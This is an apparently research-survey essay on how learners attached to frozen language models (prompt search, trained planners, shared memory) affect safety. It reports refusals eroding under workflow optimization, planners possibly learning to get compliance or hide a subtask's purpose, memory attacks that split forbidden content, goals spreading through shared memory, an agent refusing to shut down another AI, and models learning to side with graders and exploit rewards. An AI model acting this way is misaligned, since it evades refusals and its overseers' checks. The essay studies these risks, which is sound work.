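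Biddulph and Carroll chose tricks simple enough to need no written reasoning, and used only one executor. In two of the three tasks, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning, though reinforcement learning needed 20 to 160 times as many runs of the executor. Qwen3 would do the tricks when told to, so these tasks don't show whether a search could find instructions that overcome a firm refusal, such as a refusal to help with a crime.

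A search can also rewrite the program around the model, which may make the system less safe without adding a bad instruction. Shao and colleagues used an automatic search to improve a coding workflow over 20 rounds, scoring it only on ordinary programming problems. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful harmful responses rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The winning workflow generated three solutions and had the model choose the best, a common and sensible design. But the model tended to choose the more detailed solution, and a working harmful program has more detail than a refusal.

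If each of three attempts refused independently 36.3% of the time, and the last step chose a refusal only when all three attempts refused, the workflow would refuse in 0.363³, or 4.8%, of cases. Attempts at the same request aren't really independent, so the closeness to 5.6% may be partly luck. Still, the system can lose most of its refusals without any single attempt becoming less cautious. Adding a safety instruction to the last step raised refusals only to 13.1%.

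### A trained model that directs frozen ones

In the third arrangement, the learner has weights of its own. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained small open models to write advice for each task. The scaffold adds the advice to the prompt of a larger frozen model, whose answer earns a reward. GRPO then makes the small model more likely to write the kinds of advice that preceded good answers.

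On a test of calculating income tax, GPT-4.1 mini was right 64.8% of the time alone, 52.0% with an untrained advisor and 76.8% with a trained one. The same trained advisor then raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 67.2% to 85.6% without further training. The test used only 25 cases, so GPT-5.2's gain amounts to four or five of them. The drop with the untrained advisor shows that poor advice can make the frozen model less accurate.

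In another experiment, the advisor had to work out how long a review each of several users wanted, and its only feedback was a score for each review. GPT-4o mini reached 0.94 out of 1 with the trained advisor, and did worse when the researchers put every user's preference in its prompt instead. Asawa and colleagues think the advisor had adapted its wording to what worked on that model. A learner that can do this might also discover which wording gets a frozen model to comply with something it would otherwise refuse.

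AgentFlow's planner likewise adapts to the modules around it. Li and colleagues found that training the 7-billion-parameter planner raised average accuracy on six tests by 17.2 points, from 38.5%. Replacing the untrained planner with GPT-4o, a far larger model, added only 5.8 points. Training a planner to imitate GPT-4o's plans lowered accuracy by 19 points. Practice with the frozen modules therefore seems to have mattered more than a stronger model's plans.

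The Conductor has more control over the information its workers receive. For each of up to five steps, it chooses a frozen model, writes its instructions and decides which earlier replies that model is given. Nielsen and colleagues report that it averaged 77.3% across seven benchmarks, compared with 74.8% for GPT-5, the best single worker. A 3-billion-parameter version learned to choose the same workers but scored lower on a coding test, which the researchers attribute to less skilful instructions. They trained the Conductor without a KL penalty.

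A worker can refuse any subtask. But a refusal that leads to a wrong final answer reduces the Conductor's reward as much as an arithmetic mistake does, so training favours any wording, choice of worker or division of the job that gets an answer. Even without a concept of refusal, the Conductor could learn to use these, and to withhold an earlier reply that would have revealed what a subtask was for.

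It is not known whether planners learn this. None of the three papers reports a safety test among its main results. Asawa and colleagues checked that training an advisor for one purpose did not reduce the system's accuracy in mathematics, and Nielsen and colleagues wrote in their ethics statement that they foresaw no security problems or other harms specific to their method. The training tasks, such as tax, mathematics and coding, were unlikely to trigger refusals from the frozen models, so the planners had little chance to learn a workaround.

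### Updates that people can read and remove

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* distinguishes bounded, legible updates from unbounded, opaque ones. Unbounded updates can take a system arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested, and people can't read opaque ones. Both properties are matters of degree. Notes in a text file are usually near the safe end, and continual weight changes are usually near the other, although people may learn to interpret some weight changes.

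If the updates are text, a monitor can search them for signs of a new goal, and a filter can check what the agent saved. If the agent drifts too far, the developer can delete the updates and restore the tested model. None of this is easy when the learning is spread over billions of weights.

Being able to remove an update and being able to read it are separate advantages. An adapter is easy to remove but hard to read, so a developer who distrusts part of it will usually have to discard the useful part too, or use an imperfect repair. With a prompt, the developer can delete only the line they distrust. People can read every message a trained planner sends but not the policy that produces them, so even a thousand harmless messages don't show what it would write for a job where fraud is profitable.

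A bounded change can also be large. Adding a text memory to Shao and colleagues' agent cut its refusals by almost half. The change is bounded mainly because it can be undone.

Reading the updates may not reveal the problem either. Zhao and colleagues' notes would have passed a check for harmful content, because each was an honest tip for harmless work. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that summarising a conversation for later use can change the apparent source of the information and what the agent may do with it. It also describes an attack that splits forbidden content across several memories and joins it later. *DriftGuard* (2026) therefore tries to measure how much each retrieved memory contributes to a change in the agent's behaviour, instead of judging the memory by its text alone. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends storing as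 little as possible by default, in a form that people can review and revoke.

### What a test before release can miss

After months of work, even a thoroughly tested frozen model will be acting on a memory that didn't exist during the tests. The developer could write an artificial memory of the same size, but the essay argues that the chains of cause and effect in a real one, where an early success leads to a habit, which leads to new tasks and further notes, would be much harder to imitate. Regular retesting would help, but it is expensive, and companies may instead hope that the original results still hold. The essay expresses cautious optimism that they will hold well enough when the updates are text and sufficiently bounded.

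A test schedule that catches harmful changes in one system could miss them in another. A check at round 50 would have found no problem with the customer-service agent, but it was unsafe by round 60. In Zhao and colleagues' household tasks, the harmful rate rose sharply near the start and then mostly stayed high.

*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) proposes a way to measure such changes. The method saves copies of an agent's memory at different stages, runs the same test questions on each copy without letting the agent add to it, and compares the results with those of an agent that has no memory. Because the questions stay the same, harder or riskier tasks can't explain a change in the results. Agents with memory broke the rules more often than those without, and the rate tended to rise as the memory grew.

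Some developers leave dangerous information out of a model's training text, but this precaution also becomes less effective when an agent keeps learning after release. The agent can find the information later and retain it, and a malicious user could supply it in small pieces that each look innocent. This is easier to catch when the memory is stored as text, because a filter can examine what has accumulated.

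### How goals could spread through a shared memory

If several copies of a model share a memory, one copy can influence the others. At present, copies mostly influence each other through people. The essay cites Adele Lopez's account of "spiral personas", chatbot characters that persuaded users to bring them up in new chats, pass on prompts that recreate them and post descriptions of them online. When several copies of a coding agent load the same file of project notes, one copy can influence the others directly by writing a line that they read.

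Alex Mallen, whom the essay cites, argues that some values are especially likely to spread in this way. Most values give a copy little reason to care what later copies want. But a copy that desires long-term influence does have a reason, because later copies with the same desire would help to satisfy it. Even if this desire is rare, a copy that has it is more likely to try to pass it on, and Mallen thinks most desires of this kind are dangerous. The essay adds that other changes could make the problem worse. An agent might pick up a bad goal from its work, broaden it by reflecting on it, and then write it down where other copies will read it.

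Each frozen copy that read a goal in a text file would still have to adopt it. The memory experiments show that models follow stored tips about how to do a job, which is very different from adopting a goal that conflicts with their training. The essay gives examples of personas and of models trying to influence other models' training data, but no experiment in which a goal spread through a shared memory.

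Text is more dangerous than weights in one respect, because an agent that keeps everything it has learned in a few files can copy those files and start new agents with the same character, without stealing any weights. The essay still considers opaque shared memories the greater worry, because people could at least find a goal written in words.

### How continual learning might help

The essay also gives reasons why continual learning could improve alignment. Monitors could check a readable memory as well as an agent's actions and current reasoning. A developer who sees an agent misbehave could also teach it the right response straight away, which might be more robust than adding another line to the system prompt. Zhao and colleagues' refusal notes are a small test of this idea. The notes also reduced performance on harmless tasks, which suggests that a lesson can spread further than the developer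 intends. The essay leaves open whether methods for continually learning skills would work equally well for values.

Memory could also make an agent's reports about itself more useful. Some systems discard a model's reasoning once it has answered, so a model later asked to explain a bad action may no longer have access to the reasoning behind it. An agent that remembered its past actions could explain them more fully, if it was honest.

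## Whose values prevail if the learner comes to do most of the thinking?

An advisor, a prompt or a memory adds a few sentences to what a frozen model already knows. The frozen model still does most of the thinking, so its dispositions shape most of the system's work. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects this to change. He argues that an AI system able to go far beyond human knowledge would have to get that ability from a learner that pursues results, and that the learner's objective would then govern what the system does. His argument is about whole AI systems, but it also applies to a frozen model with a learner attached if the learner keeps growing and the frozen model doesn't.

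### Two sources of competence

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Byrnes starts from the fact that random actions would almost never build a company or found a new science, so an AI that does such things must have some way of finding the right actions. Byrnes thinks only two ways work in practice. Either the AI imitates skilled people, or it has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them, which Byrnes calls consequentialism.

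Language models mostly imitate, according to Byrnes's earlier essay *Foom & Doom 2*. A model that has learned to predict the next word of human text can also write that word, so it acts like the people it predicts without being rewarded for it. Byrnes illustrates this with made-up numbers for a hard mathematical proof. The chance of a correct answer might be 1 in 10⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human preferences and 30% after reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check. In this example, pretraining multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷ and all later training by 300.

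A model that imitates human text picks up decent behaviour from it. People who are kind in a text usually don't turn on each other as soon as the situation changes, so a model that imitates them usually doesn't either. Training on human preferences then removes rude and incoherent answers. It can't separate lasting kindness from kindness that would end once betrayal became advantageous, because the two look the same during training, so Byrnes expects the ratio between them to stay where pretraining left it. Rewarding success at tasks by any available means shifts the ratio toward the temporary kind.

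Byrnes's numbers describe ability, and a part's share of the ability can be very different from its share of the values. A departure of only about 1.5 nats from the pretrained model can raise the frequency of an act from 0.1% to 30%, and that act could be a harmful one. So a learner that adds little ability can still change the system's conduct a lot. A learner that adds most of the ability also doesn't necessarily determine the values, so Byrnes needs a further argument to show that it does.

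### Can a frozen imitator keep learning?

Byrnes imagines millions of language models in a sealed box with a virtual world, left to run for the equivalent of thousands of years. People in a similar position invented language, science and industry without anyone supplying training data. Byrnes thinks language models as we know them couldn't do the same, because they imitate what people know much better than they imitate how people learn. If a model reads the diaries of a thousand people who each spent a month studying category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, it will learn category theory and the usual beginners' mistakes, but not how to make sense of some other new subject.

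A thought experiment about linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, gives the reason. Suppose developers remove every trace of the subject from a model's training text, then put several linear algebra textbooks in the prompt and ask hard questions that the books don't answer directly. Byrnes predicts the model would fail, however long it reasoned.

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token takes one pass through a fixed number of layers. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. Byrnes thinks that one pass has too few layers to build all these concepts from nothing. The model can write notes to itself, but it reads them on the next pass with the same weights, so they make no more sense to it than the textbooks. A student would take notes too, but weeks of study would also change the student's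 brain. If the student sent the finished notes back in time, their earlier self would still need those weeks of study.

Critics reply that notes can do more than this. The later layers may work out part of an idea, the model can write that part down in simple words, and the early layers can take it in quickly on the next pass. Reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations that suit its own way of reading, and to try another when one fails. Byrnes answers that this only produces a better textbook, and doubts any textbook would be good enough. Some critics also think the test is too demanding, because a lot of valuable research adds only a little to concepts a model already has.

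Another proposal is to put the new knowledge in an adapter. Recent methods can produce a LoRA adapter from a document almost instantly, and a system could let its adapter grow while the original weights stay frozen. Byrnes doesn't regard these methods as the kind of learning at issue. If a later method qualified, the frozen weights might not constrain much, because a full-rank adapter can turn a frozen matrix into any other matrix of the same size.

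Byrnes also cited mathematics, where language models had apparently not produced useful new concepts. A critic pointed to a successful new system that uses a program called Lean to check a language model's proofs, but conceded that the system probably hadn't invented such concepts either. Byrnes replied that people did mathematics long before they had programs to check it. Reports like these describe the models of their time, so they are weak evidence of what later models can't do.

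Success in mathematics would be weak evidence about whose objective governs a system. A proof is either correct or not, so rewarding correct proofs nearly always rewards what the developer wants, and success doesn't show what the system would do if the two differed. Byrnes thinks a different kind of AI is more likely to go far beyond human knowledge, but allows that language models could do so too, though only if developers changed them to rely on consequentialism. If reinforcement learning takes language models that far, Byrnes will have been too pessimistic about their abilities, but the worry about their objectives will apply sooner.

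### Who decides which ideas to keep?

A system that learns for centuries has to select among its new ideas. Byrnes argues that if it kept whatever seemed right, its errors would compound, so it has to select ideas by their results. Each idea it keeps influences later ones. Eventually nearly everything the system knows would come from this selection, and the influence of pretraining would fade.

Byrnes thinks a learner of this kind is ruthless by default. A reward can respond only to lies the grader detects, so a penalty for lying teaches the learner to avoid getting caught. People learn from results too, but most aren't ruthless. Byrnes's explanation is that evolution built social instincts into the brain's own rewards. Programmers might build something similar into an AI, though nobody yet knows how to write such a reward, and Byrnes believes a superintelligence could care about how it acts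 as well as about outcomes. So even if Byrnes is right that the learner's objective will prevail, the result might not be ruthless.

One reply is that character training can continue alongside the other learning. Suppose a system gets ten units of training on results and one unit of character training each month. Pretraining's share of the total shrinks toward zero, but character training stays at about 9% of each month's training. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* mentions a protocol in which a model gets a small amount of character training every day before it goes back to work. Whether 9% would be enough depends on what happens when character training and training on results conflict. In the experiment by Khursheed and colleagues, character training slowed the learning of harmful answers without preventing it, but the model received that training only once, beforehand.

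Another reply is that people interpret new experience through values they already hold. A charity fundraiser will learn which appeals bring in the most money. If one of them worked by deceiving donors, the fundraiser can recognise that it defeated the purpose and decide not to use it again. An AI could check what it learns against its character in the same way. A commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* adds that people who could remember only the last hour might still invent a great deal by taking obsessive notes, and that their social instincts would keep them from becoming ruthless.

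Byrnes doubts that a less capable supervisor can oversee an AI that keeps learning. This may limit how well a frozen model can check what a learner has learned, although it seems well suited to the task because its own weights can't drift. Suppose the AI has spent six months planning a start-up. Each decision depends on knowledge the supervisor lacks, so checking one decision in a thousand could take almost as much work as checking them all. If the supervisor learns the background, it meets the same ideas that may have changed the other AI's motives. A frozen supervisor would have to learn through its memory, and its judgements would then depend on that memory as well as on the weights its developer tested. Lacking the background matters less when the harm is obvious without it, as it would be if the AI tried to copy customers' passwords.

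### New beliefs and old values

Even if no reward opposes the frozen model's values, new beliefs can change what those values lead it to do. Seth Herd makes this argument in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025), where AGI means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. A child who finds out that meat comes from killing animals may become a vegetarian without caring about animals any more than before. Similarly, an agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest toward people might conclude that some AI systems are people and store that conclusion in its memory. It may then refuse to shut down another AI, even though its values haven't changed.

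Herd still considers it important to align the underlying model, because the learning agent is built around it. Doing so may not be enough, since the agent can reason about its goals and remember its conclusions. A model without memory might reach the same conclusions in one conversation, but would lose them when the conversation ended. Freezing the weights doesn't prevent the agent's beliefs about its goals from changing, because the agent stores new beliefs in its memory.

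An agent that reflects on its values may make them more coherent over time, a process Herd calls value crystallization. It could end in reflective stability, where further reflection no longer changes the values. According to Herd, this could turn out well or badly, and the end point is hard to predict.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* quotes Richard Ngo, who describes one way it could happen. In value systematisation, an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. Ngo's main example is a person who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian, caring mostly about total welfare. The simpler value can lead to views that many people welcome, such as concern for animals. But an extreme utilitarian who cares only about ending suffering could recommend mass murder.

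It isn't obvious that an agent would question its highest goals at all, since it could think about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worthwhile. The essay on continual learning acknowledges that other researchers doubt it, and gives several possible causes:

- An agent with the goals of being helpful and harmless will meet requests where it can't be both, and may settle the matter by ranking one above the other.
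- Developers may ask for reflection. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models says that the company hopes Claude will examine its core values and endorse them.
- Some situations are so new that people have no settled preferences about them, so an agent can't simply do what people want.
- A change in worldview can have moral consequences. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that personal identity is nothing beyond psychological continuity, and inferred that it makes no sense to care greatly about one's own future and not at all about other people's.

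Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* builds on Herd and warns that an AI that schemes only occasionally at first could come to scheme consistently through its long-term memories.

So far there is little evidence for any of this. Herd mentions chatbots that claimed to be self-aware and long conversations between models that ended in talk of revolution, but calls these signals noisy. The memory experiments show that stored text can change how often a model refuses, but they don't show that a model has revised its values by reasoning about them. Herd proposes letting agents with existing memory tools form new beliefs in text-based virtual worlds, which wouldn't require very capable agents.

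### Do the values belong to a character?

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) suggests that the values belong to a character the frozen model plays, and not to the model itself, as this section has assumed so far. In pretraining, a language model learns to simulate many characters, because predicting a story or a debate requires some idea of what the people in it want. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose traits mostly determine how the product behaves.

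This would explain emergent misalignment, since a character who slips security flaws into someone's code is probably malicious in other ways too. It also explains why training on the same code does little wider damage if the prompts ask for the flaws, because writing them then shows only that the character follows instructions.

If this account is right, freezing the weights preserves all the characters the model can play but doesn't determine which one it plays. A learner that writes the prompts could bring out a different character without changing the weights or giving the Assistant a reason to misbehave.

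Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant accounts for. They describe several possibilities:

- On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only as a mask.
- On the "operating system" view, the network is a neutral simulator, and any goals belong to the characters it simulates.
- On the "router" view, training adds a simple mechanism that chooses which character to play.

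The router view is the most relevant to systems with a separate learner. Suppose developers train a model to keep users engaged, and it learns to switch characters whenever a user seems bored. The system then pursues engagement even if none of the characters cares about it. Marks and colleagues expect a router inside the network to be much less sophisticated than the characters, with a goal developers could predict from the training. A planner that chooses prompts for a frozen model is a router outside the network, and it wouldn't be simple if it did most of the thinking.

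One experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that the Assistant's preferences can affect text the Assistant isn't writing. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user, in which a coin toss would decide between an ordinary probability problem and a request for help poisoning a city's water. The message stopped just before the result of the toss, which the model had to predict. It gave a probability of 88% to the result that led to the harmless task and 1% to the other. Over many such messages, the pretrained version of the model typically gave each result about 50%. Marks and colleagues don't think observations like this one settle which view is right.

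Marks and colleagues give reasons to expect characters to remain important. A trained model already has detailed knowledge of how characters pursue goals, so adapting a character is easier than learning to pursue goals from scratch. But programs have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level from rewards alone, with no human character to build on, so more reinforcement learning could produce goals that belong to no character. Marks and colleagues did not notice characters becoming less important in 2025, when reinforcement learning grew substantially, but they consider it possible later.

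*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona account for the sake of argument but argues that a persona won't keep a superintelligence safe. Suppose Claude controls a robot that is going to make coffee, and a baby is in the way. A kind character won't think of kicking the baby aside, or will reject the idea if it comes up. But a superintelligence would face choices involving concepts that nobody in its training text had, so the model would have to extrapolate what the character would want. Rewards for programming and mathematics would shape that extrapolation. People don't form their values this way, so the essay expects the results to differ from what people would want if they grew wiser.

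A commenter replies that people who made themselves superintelligent would have no examples of kind superhuman beings to follow either, so the objection may count against almost any route to superintelligence. Another points out that a model would mostly keep the motives that earlier training had strengthened, including any resentment the character had suppressed while it was weak, rather than suddenly realise it was superintelligent and have to guess what such a being wants. Heavy reinforcement learning might also distort the existing character instead of selecting a new one, a prediction that a comment on *the persona selection model* attributes to the scenario *AI 2027*.

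If the core stays frozen, further training can neither distort nor develop the character in its weights, so the learner has to extend the system's values to new situations. A planner that started as a copy of the safety-trained model would at least begin with the same character, unlike one that started from a model without safety training.

### What rewards do to a whole model

Højmark and colleagues measured how rewards changed a model during training. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its actions. Besides the test with the broken promise, they used documents to give versions of o3 opposite beliefs about minor points of programming style, such as whether graders or users preferred double quotation marks. On average over 14 coding tests, versions from later in training sided more with the grader against users or developers,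 although the trend varied from test to test. When the documents described a disagreement that didn't involve the grader, later versions differed comparatively little from earlier ones. Training therefore seems to have made the model pay more attention to graders in particular, not just to whatever the documents said.

They also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model, and a version of it that had learned to exploit flawed rewards. Changing the model's belief about the grader shifted the original model's behaviour toward the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, and the exploiting version's by 86. Reward-seeking may be hard to train away, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants gets as much reward as one that shares the developer's aims. However, the o3 versions had received no safety training, so the results don't show how common reward-seeking would be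 in a finished product.

A trait can spread in training even if nothing rewards it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form,

change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with success / average success.

Suppose half of a model's attempts include reasoning about the grader, and 60% of these succeed, compared with 40% of the others. The covariance between such reasoning and success is 0.05, and the average success is 0.5. If training favours attempts in proportion to their success, the share that includes this reasoning rises by 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1, from 50% to 60%. After another round it is 69%. In a small simulation trained with GRPO, a trait that was correlated with good actions but absent from the reward rose, and one with a negative correlation fell. A trait that appears in none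 of the attempts can't spread.

Varied training may favour reward-seeking. If a model trains in 100 environments instead of one, with the same total amount of training, a habit that helps in only one of them gets 1% of the training, but thinking about what the grader wants can help in all of them. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to show that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at the start. The boundary is roughly a straight line when variety and the initial frequency of reward-seeking are plotted on logarithmic scales. The o3 results are consistent with the toy model but don't test it, because Højmark and colleagues compared stages of one training run, not runs with different amounts of variety.

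In these studies, training changes the whole model. Whether the results apply to a learner added to a frozen model depends partly on what the learner can represent. A planner with billions of parameters can form beliefs about its grader. A network that corrects a robot's movements probably can't, although it can still learn to exploit a flawed reward. A memory can hold a note about what reviewers like, but the note has an effect only if the frozen model acts on it.

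The learner also needs to practise on varied tasks, and training can strengthen reward-seeking only if some of the learner's attempts show it. A planner that works on many kinds of job could easily meet both conditions. It must then be able to act on what it has learned. If the harmful step requires the frozen model's cooperation, a reward-seeking planner still has to find a request that the model accepts. A planner that does most of the thinking itself depends less on that cooperation, so the results for whole models are more likely to apply to it.

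The frozen core can't become more reward-seeking, but it may have become so before the developer froze it. Someone who built a system around the late version of o3 would start with a core that already tended to side with its grader. The core also may not stay frozen. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that continual learning through weight changes may be closer than researchers commonly assume. If developers used it to train the core on rewards from its daily work, the whole model would be the learner, as it was in the o3 experiment.
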